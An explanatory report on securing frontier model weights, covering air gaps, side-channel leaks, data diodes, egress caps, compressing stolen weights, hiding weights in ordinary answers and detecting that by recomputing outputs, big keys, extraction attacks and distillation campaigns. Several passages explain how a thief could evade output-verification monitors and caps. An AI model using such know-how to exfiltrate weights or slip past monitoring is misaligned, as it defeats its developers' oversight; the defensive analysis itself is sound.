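An air gap protects weights from a distant attacker with any amount of computing power, because the attacker receives no data to analyze. A one-time pad also withstands unlimited computing power, but Shannon proved mathematically that it reveals nothing about the message. The protection from an air gap depends on a building and the people in it, so somebody has to keep checking that the gap is intact.

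### What disconnection removes

A remote attacker can't use a stolen password or a software flaw against a machine that isn't connected to any network. This removes most of the routes that intruders have used against AI companies so far.

A true air gap also ends the dependence on encrypted links. If the weights never travel over a cable outside the building, a spy has no ciphertext to record and decrypt later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this idea to data centres that outsiders monitor. In its design, confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

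Air-gapped machines still rely on cryptography. Staff have to carry in software updates, and the machines check the signatures on them. Someone who could forge those signatures might get a malicious program onto the machines through an honest employee who unknowingly carries it in.

### Isolated networks and private ones

Under NIST's definition, which the software vendor Shakudo repeats, two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data moves between them only when a person carries it across.

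A private network behind a firewall doesn't meet this definition. VIDIZMO, another vendor, explains that such a network has a physical route to the outside, and rules determine what may use it. An administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can open the route by adding a rule. An engineer can also open it by mistake.

Some networks that their designers call air-gapped still rely partly on computational security. The network in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, for example, has no connection to the outside world but joins several sites by encrypted links. Thiergart and colleagues add physical protection where the risk is greatest. They require any traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the secure area to run through hardened conduits with alarms, even if it is encrypted, and they prohibit direct network connections between enclaves.

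Each enclave is connected to the wider SL5 network because researchers need to send requests to the model and get answers. An intruder who reached the wider network would have a route to the machines that hold the weights, although a cap on outgoing data would limit how much they could take.

### Stuxnet and later crossings

The standard example of an attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives. It exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows, and parts of it carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Inside the plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts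 estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

It is still uncertain how the first copy got in. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped. If so, the attackers crossed the gap by recruiting someone who was allowed inside.

Stuxnet was sabotage, so it could succeed without sending anything back. A thief also has to get data out, and spies have done that. In October 2024 the Slovak security company ESET described a group called GoldenJackal, which had built tools to steal files from isolated computers. It targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus and, between 2022 and 2024, a government organisation in Europe. Employees unknowingly carried the stolen files on USB drives that they moved between isolated and connected machines.

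Military networks have had the same problem. In 2008 a malicious program spread to classified American systems from an infected flash drive at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, later called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

In 2021 ESET reviewed 17 sets of tools that attackers had built over 15 years to target isolated networks. All 17 used USB drives, and ESET found no case of an attacker relying on sound or radio signals. The review suggests that defenders should focus on USB drives first, but it can't rule out the use of sound or radio, because those signals would be harder to detect afterwards.

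A drive is also by far the fastest way to get data out. Someone who walks out with a four-terabyte drive in one minute moves more than 500 billion bits a second. Removing a drive need not look suspicious, because data centres replace failed parts all the time. A technician may take away a broken drive that still contains readable weights. The company can prevent this by encrypting its drives or destroying failed ones on site.

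Incoming equipment is also a risk, because a supplier or someone along the delivery route could hide a transmitter in it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend examining critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also require outside data to stay in a separate staging area while software checks it for hidden attacks on the model. They concede that current checks can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, so poisoned training data could be approved and brought across the gap.

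### Unintended signals

Working computers give off radio waves, light, sound and heat, all of which can carry information. The US government calls this problem, and the defences against it, TEMPEST. Ordinary equipment sometimes leaks information by accident, but most of the academic research concerns malicious software that is already on the isolated machine and deliberately uses these signals to send data to a nearby receiver. To install that software, an attacker first has to cross the gap some other way.

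*LED-it-GO* (2017) lists the highest reported rates for each type of signal and adds its own result of 4,000 bits a second for light.

| Type of signal | Highest reported rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | 4,800 bits a second | About 5 to 10 metres |
| Optical | 4,000 bits a second | Line of sight |
| Acoustic | Under 100 bits a second | About 15 metres |
| Thermal | 8 bits an hour | 40 centimetres |

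Sound can carry data further than the table suggests. *DiskFiltration* (2016) cites an experiment that sent 20 bits a second over 19.7 metres, and another in which smartphones communicated up to 30 metres apart. Heat carries data very slowly, but *BitWhisper* (2015) showed that it could do so in both directions between neighbouring computers. The earlier methods the paper reviewed could only send data out.

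Researchers have kept adding to the list, and *SmartAttack* (2025) also includes magnetic fields and vibration. Metal shielding that stops radio waves doesn't necessarily stop magnetic fields. *ODINI* (2018) describes magnetic signals that escape from a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure meant to block electromagnetic signals. The full title of *COVID-bit* (2022) includes advice to keep at least two metres away from an air-gapped computer.

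These methods don't always work. *SPECTER* (October 2026) tested signals that use the power supply to USB devices. The signals carried data out of ordinary Windows and Ubuntu computers, but did not get through with some combinations of computer, device and receiver. The method can also cause visible notifications or interrupt the device, which might alert the user.

All these rates come from tests on a few machines, usually with a conveniently placed receiver. A noisy data centre with thick walls would make reception harder. But nobody has shown that the published rates are the highest possible, and states may have better equipment than universities.

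### Large weights and short keys

At 1,000 bits a second, a signal would take about 250 years to carry a one-terabyte file of weights:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10^9 seconds.

A 256-bit AES key would take a quarter of a second. The table shows the times for other secrets at the same rate.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | 256 bits | 0.26 seconds |
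| Two-page description of a training method | 4 kilobytes | 32 seconds |
| 10,000 lines of code | 400 kilobytes | 53 minutes |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | About 250 years |

An air gap with a few small leaks therefore protects weights very well but does little to protect short secrets such as keys. Training methods are closer to keys than to weights in this respect.

The difference in size also affects how a company should encrypt its backups. Suppose it keeps an AES-encrypted copy of the weights outside the isolated building and the key inside. A thief who has the copy needs only a quarter of a second of leaked signal to decrypt it. With a one-time pad, the thief would need the whole terabyte of pad, which would take 250 years to leak at the same rate. The pad's size is usually its main drawback, but here it protects the weights. Keeping the encrypted copy inside the building would also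 solve the problem, but a fire could then destroy both the backup and the original.

Two recent proposals accept that some data will leak. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a data centre whose operator has agreed to monitoring but may try to cheat. Its author estimates, after three weeks of research, that tolerating a leak of a few thousand bits a second would make the defences much simpler and cheaper. At 5,000 bits a second, a terabyte would still take about 50 years to leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which deals with similar monitoring, calls trying to stop every bit "likely futile". Accepting some leakage is reasonable for weights but would be unsafe for a master key, so keys belong in hardware that never releases them, even inside an isolated building.

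### Can a faster computer read a weaker signal?

Up to a point, it can. Better processing can pick out a signal that simpler equipment would miss, so computing power isn't entirely irrelevant to an air gap. But there is a limit that no amount of processing can exceed, which Shannon published in 1948. For a signal in ordinary random noise, the greatest rate at which anyone can receive data reliably is

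C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

B is the width of the frequency range the signal uses, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the receiver.

If a signal uses a 10,000-hertz range of frequencies and arrives as strong as the noise, the limit is 10,000 bits a second. If shielding cuts the signal's power to a millionth, the limit falls to about 0.014 bits a second, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. A terabyte would then take at least about 18 million years to leak, but a 256-bit key could leak in about five hours.

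This is the closest an air gap comes to an information-theoretic guarantee. The formula is a theorem, but engineers have to measure the values they put into it, and those values can change. A receiver closer to the wall gets a stronger signal, and a worn door seal lets more of it through. The engineers also have to know which signals to measure, and researchers keep finding new ones, as described above.

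### One-way links

An isolated network sometimes needs a steady supply of data, such as software updates or sensor readings. Carrying drives back and forth is slow and gives malicious software a way in and out. A data diode is a hardware link that lets data flow in only one direction, typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. An intruder who takes over the software at both ends still can't send anything backwards, because the receiving end has no light source. A firewall can't guarantee this, because its rules can change.

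What the diode protects depends on which way it points.

| Direction | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Into the isolated network | Data leaving through the link | Malicious files entering |
| Out of the isolated network | Commands and malicious files entering through the link | Secrets leaving at the full speed of the link |

A company that wants to stop theft should use an inward diode, while a power station that wants to publish its readings without letting anyone interfere with its controls needs an outward one. An inward diode would not have stopped Stuxnet, because it could do its damage without sending any data out.

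The receiver can't report missing data, because that would require a return path. If the link lost 1% of its packets at random and the sender sent each one three times, about one packet in a million would still be missing. A terabyte file sent in 1,000-byte packets would then have about 1,000 gaps. The sender can add error-correcting codes so that the receiver can fill such gaps itself.

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes a terminal that runs an AI model without any outgoing connection. The terminal receives data through a broadcast or a diode, and gets its session keys through a separate optical channel. Srinivasan and Vasu present a formal argument that this removes many threats compared with a firewall. The argument depends on the link being one-way, so it can't replace an inspection of the hardware. They have filed a provisional patent application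 on parts of the design, which gives them an interest in its success.

A model that answers questions from outside its isolated network needs traffic in both directions. The company could use one diode for the questions and another for the answers, but the pair would form a two-way connection. An attacker could send a harmful request through the first and receive stolen data through the second. The diodes still help, because they force all traffic through two known points where the company can check and limit it. But each diode's one-way guarantee no longer protects the whole system, whose security depends heavily on the software that handles the questions.

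RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities of this type for running trained models at security level 5. They would combine diodes with strict separation between parts of the system, and engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between those parts work as intended. Such proofs can rule out flaws in the rules, but they can't rule out an extra cable that someone has installed. RAND considers the technology ready and recommends starting detailed designs and prototypes.

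### What an inspector has to confirm

The SL5 draft gives some idea of how much there is to check. Its secure areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings that block sound and radio signals. It bans windows unless safety rules require them, and any windows must be shielded and impossible to open. The power supply needs its own filtering, because changes in electricity use can reveal what a computer is doing. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and they enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in.

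Thiergart and colleagues have not settled several of these requirements, including how much signal the shielded racks must block and whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also ask whether a company can meaningfully certify its own building. In the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the building, whereas the US government inspects and accredits secure rooms for its own secrets. Government inspection would be better evidence that a building is secure, since a company under pressure to start training has a reason to overlook a problem.

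An inspection can prove that an air gap is broken, for example by finding an unauthorised cable, but it can't prove that the gap is intact, because the search may have missed a connection. Repeated searches and surprise visits make a hidden connection less likely but never rule it out. Under MIRI's compute-verification design, guards and inspectors must confirm that devices are wired correctly but don't have to examine the inside of every chip, which is meant to keep the task manageable. The design also doesn't rely on tamper-evident seals or signing keys as the only defence against counterfeit hardware.

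### Frontier models on isolated government systems

Governments already run frontier models on networks that the public can't reach. The US military announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covering networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) called Level 7 a semi-official term and reported in May that some of the companies had signed contracts while others were still settling the details.

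The military was using such models on classified systems before these agreements. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that it had relied on a single model and had moved about 90% of that work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

Google offers a version of its cloud that runs without a connection to the public internet. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that it was approved for secret and top-secret work, and Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* reports that Google's Gemini models are cleared to run on it. Google has also discussed installing its own AI chips at classified sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026).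 Palantir, a data-analysis company, offers US agencies NVIDIA's Nemotron models in air-gapped installations, where the agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights (Mitchell, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, 2026).

A classified network isn't necessarily strictly air-gapped. The US military's main secret-level network connects bases around the world through encrypted links, so it depends partly on cryptography. These installations exist mainly to protect the government's data. Nemotron's original weights are public, so isolation adds nothing to their secrecy. For a company whose weights are secret, each installation creates another copy in a building that the company may not control. That building may be better guarded than the company's own, but the company has to rely more on others to protect its weights.

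### The cost of isolation

An air-gapped system cannot serve customers over the internet, which is how AI companies earn most of their money. RAND recommends its secure data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most other work.

Isolation also slows research. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming inside the Weight Enclaves, so a researcher can't try out a line of code on the weights and see what happens. Even milder restrictions can slow work. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. That complaint was about an unclassified platform that didn't allow AI agents, and an isolated one would probably be no more convenient.

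Companies have begun to disconnect some of their work anyway. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, but considers complete isolation infeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

It makes sense for a company to start by isolating weights that don't need to be online, such as backups and models it has decided not to release, because doing so won't lose it any customers. Once it offers a model to the public, it has to put copies on connected machines, and an air gap around the original doesn't protect those copies.

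## Can limits on outgoing data bound what a thief can take?

A machine that serves customers has to send data out, but the company can limit how much leaves each day. This egress limit sets a minimum time for stealing the weights over the network, and even a thief with unlimited computing power can't shorten it. If the limit is 50 gigabytes a day, copying out a one-terabyte file takes at least 20 days.

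### Counting the bits

Suppose a thief receives B bits from inside the data centre and then has to name the secret file. There are only 2^B different messages of that length. The thief names one file for each message, so at most 2^B files could ever be named. If the true file is one of 2^n equally likely files, the thief's chance of naming it is at most

2^B ÷ 2^n = 2^(B − n).

A thief who is 100 bits short of the full secret has at most one chance in 2^100 of recovering it. This bound holds for any code or cipher the thief uses to pack the data, because the argument only counts possible messages. The argument needs no hardness assumption, so the bound is information-theoretic.

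The count has to include everything the thief can observe. If an intruder can choose which of 1,024 moments to send an answer, that choice carries ten more bits, which a meter that counts only the contents will miss. The cap also has to cover the whole site, because a generous cap on each server would not stop ten thousand servers from each sending a different 100 megabytes of a one-terabyte file.

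The formula assumes that every possible file is equally likely. Real weights contain patterns, and a thief may accept a slightly damaged copy, so the relevant size is that of the smallest file that still gives a useful model.

| Daily cap | One terabyte | Compressed to a quarter | Compressed to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 day | 6 hours | 90 minutes |
| 50 gigabytes | 20 days | 5 days | 30 hours |
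| 1 gigabyte | 2.7 years | 250 days | 63 days |
| 100 megabytes | 27 years | 6.8 years | 1.7 years |

A company can also choose how long a model must stay safe and calculate the cap from that. If a thief can compress the model to 100 gigabytes, keeping it safe for a year requires a cap below 274 megabytes a day.

### How small can stolen weights get?

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their original size, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief doesn't need that while sending the model out, and so can compress it much further and restore the lost performance later with some extra training.

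Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this on two small open models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). The scores below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Exam score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Uncompressed | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Uncompressed | 70.5% |
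| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model is about a fourteenth of its usual 16-bit size and loses less than two points on the exam. The exam score understates the damage, because on ordinary web text the compressed model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. The larger model lost more, but it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one. Even a billion tokens is only about 0.01% of what the original training used.

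In the 50-gigabyte example, a terabyte could hold a trillion weights at eight bits each, so compressing them to a quarter of that size leaves two bits per weight. The tests suggest that a thief would have a working but somewhat weaker model after five days.

Frontier models may compress better. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to their original values at 0.1 bits each. At that rate, the trillion-weight model would shrink to 12.5 gigabytes, which could be sent out under the cap in six hours. But they did not fully test whether a model compressed that far still works. Nobody has proved a lower limit on the size of a useful copy, so the counting bound gives the exact number of bits a thief can take, but not whether they are enough for a useful copy.

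The company can train the model to be harder to compress, but this training raised the size of a compressed copy by only 3–10%. A hidden mark in the weights looks more useful, although it doesn't prevent theft. The mark took a tenth of a second to add and recorded when and where the company had made the marked copy. It survived further training, but the researchers did not test it against a thief trying to remove it.

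### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A public service can't set its cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. If 100 million people each received ten pages of text a day, the service would send out about three terabytes daily. An intruder on the server could impersonate many of those customers and hide pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them.

Brown and colleagues estimated how quickly this could work for a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. They assumed the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. The table gives the times that follow from their figures.

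| What each customer receives in a day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and 32-fold compression would noticeably damage the models in the tests above. But the difference between text and video is so large that it should remain even if some of the assumptions are wrong. A company can keep the language model on separate servers from the programs that make images, speech and video, so that the link out of the language-model servers only has to carry text.

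Checking the model's answers further limits how much data a thief can hide in them. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers are all determined by a starting value called a seed. A trusted second server with the same prompt and seed can therefore recompute the answer. To hide data, a thief has to change some tokens, and comparing the two answers exposes the changes. However, small rounding differences sometimes lead uncompromised servers to choose different tokens when the choice is close, so a careful thief can avoid detection by making changes that look like these differences.

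Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculated in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that, with this check, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic from a 30-billion-weight model to carry stolen data. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The same reduction would stretch the 20 days in the earlier example to about 11 years, and the five days for a compressed copy to 2.7 years. This guarantee is weaker than the cap's because it depends on measurements of how often honest servers disagree. The check also requires a second server that holds the weights and that the intruder hasn't reached.

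A patient thief can keep any single answer from looking suspicious. The method in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore adds up weak evidence across many answers, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, model and equipment stay as they were during calibration. In tests on four models, the method caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

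Thieves who knew the seed did better. On one model, they sent 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection in every test of 250 answers. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit key would take only 8,400, or around 30 answers as long as those in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking answers can slow the theft of weights but can't stop small secrets from leaking.

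### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and describes them as more experimental than the company's other main security measures, which follow practices established elsewhere. Security systems can also block suspicious transfers.

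Anthropic reported that setting the limits had an immediate benefit, because its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped them detect and respond to intrusions. The longer-term aim is an outgoing data rate so low that an attacker who has taken over much of the system would still struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits would help it prepare.

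Anthropic's description of the control does not give the size of the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how many days it would delay a theft. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers on checking answers, which suggests the company takes the approach seriously but doesn't show that Anthropic uses it.

### Outlets and meters

The counting bound covers only the channels the company counts. Data can also leave through backups, error logs, remote maintenance, copies sent to other data centres, storage devices that a technician carries out, and unintended signals that cross air gaps. A single uncapped connection for administrators could make a strict cap on customer traffic worthless. Legitimate transfers of weights are a particular problem because each new data centre needs a full copy, and the company has to either exempt it from the cap or carry it on a drive. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing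 exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among its unfinished work.

The intruder also must not be able to change the cap. If the same administrator account controls both the servers and the cap, an intruder who steals that account can remove the cap. A separate hardware device with a fixed maximum speed is much harder to change remotely, which is why RAND and the SL5 draft both call for physical limits. An old network card that can't send faster than ten million bits a second could send at most 108 gigabytes a day, whatever software the intruder installed.

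Many AI companies rent their computers, so another company owns the network cables and the equipment that measures outgoing data. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights can be no safer than its computing provider makes them. This is right for egress limits, since the provider's staff could add a connection that the AI company never sees. Confidential computing might still stop the provider from reading the weights, but the egress limit would no longer be an independent safeguard.

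### Very large keys

A data limit high enough for a model to answer one customer is also high enough for a 256-bit key to leak. In *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016) proposed making the key so large that malicious software can't send it out unnoticed. The drawback is almost entirely the extra storage, and encryption stays fast.

Suppose two sites share a one-terabyte random key. For each new message, the sender picks a fresh random number and sends it openly. Both sites use that number to select the same few hundred positions in the big key, then hash the bits there into an ordinary short key for that message.

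If a thief has copied half of the big key, the thief knows about half of the selected bits and has to guess the rest. The chance of getting any one bit right is 3/4, so with 309 positions the chance of getting them all right is below 2^-128. A cleverer thief could instead send out a compact summary of the whole key and then guess each bit correctly about 89% of the time, so the sites would need about 760 positions to keep the same protection. The main result of Bellare and colleagues bounds any thief's chance of success, whatever information about the key the thief sent out.

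Reading hundreds of scattered positions from a slow drive takes most of the time. Bellare and Dai (2017) reduced the number of reads by taking a block of bits from each position. Researchers have also designed public-key versions, in which the sender needs only a small public key and the receiver stores the big secret. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) is part of this work.

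A big key still needs a strict egress limit. Under a cap of 50 gigabytes a day, a thief could send out half of a one-terabyte key in ten days. Someone who can walk out with a drive can take the whole key. The security is also only computational, because the message key is short and the method relies on a hash function and a cipher.

The most serious gap is that a big key protects a message only if the thief lost access before the sender picked the random number. Malicious software still running when the message arrives can work out its short key and send out just those 32 bytes. A big key therefore suits a link that carries new messages after an intruder has gone, but does little for a weights file already encrypted on a disk the intruder can reach. A one-time pad is better for that file because no short key decrypts all of it.

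### What answers reveal about the weights

No encryption can hide a model completely from its customers, because the answers they read depend on the weights.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used only OpenAI's public service to recover the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also worked out the internal width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. They did not recover any other layers. The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. OpenAI, for instance, stopped customers' adjustments to token scores from affecting the probabilities it reported.

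Researchers have recovered far more of much smaller networks. In 2024 a team that included Adi Shamir attacked an image classifier with 1.2 million weights. The team took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer to complete a step that had previously required searching 2^256 possibilities. A 2025 attack recovered nearly a million weights from a classifier that returned only a label for each image, without scores.

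Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University published a defence against such attacks in 2025. It changes how a company trains the network and adds no work when the network runs. The defence changed accuracy by less than 1%. Attacks extracted the weights of unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours, but sustained attempts on protected networks failed. None of this transfers directly to language models, which are much larger and take words as input instead of finely adjustable numbers.

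The counting argument also applies to customers. If a model chooses among about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. Recovering a terabyte of incompressible weights exactly would therefore take at least 470 billion tokens of answers, and probably far more, since most of an answer reveals little about any particular weight. A rival who only wants a model with similar abilities needs far fewer tokens.

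### Copying abilities through mass queries

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a normal way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model. American companies object when rivals secretly distill their models. OpenAI has raised the problem since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

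The numbers grew quickly. Anthropic (2026) published these counts in September.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

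An egress limit would not have stopped even the largest campaign. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, or about four kilobytes, Alibaba's exchanges would total roughly 600 gigabytes over three months, which is less than seven gigabytes a day. The traffic looks like ordinary business because each answer goes to a paying account.

The counts come from a competitor of the accused companies, but the US government supports the general charge. In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and said they had taken billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but counts of exchanges can't establish that because they don't measure how much a model learned.

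Brown and colleagues note that distilled models have typically performed much worse than the originals. Anthropic, however, found significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. These findings are compatible because a weaker model can improve a great deal and still remain behind. For a rival that already has chips and engineers, buying a model's answers is probably easier than stealing its weights from a well-guarded data centre.

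Companies can make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Anthropic also blocks requests that it confidently links to a campaign and asks some suspicious customers to prove their identity. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, but a wrongly suspected customer could then get worse answers without knowing why.

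Restricting who can use a model is more effective but excludes most customers. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public.
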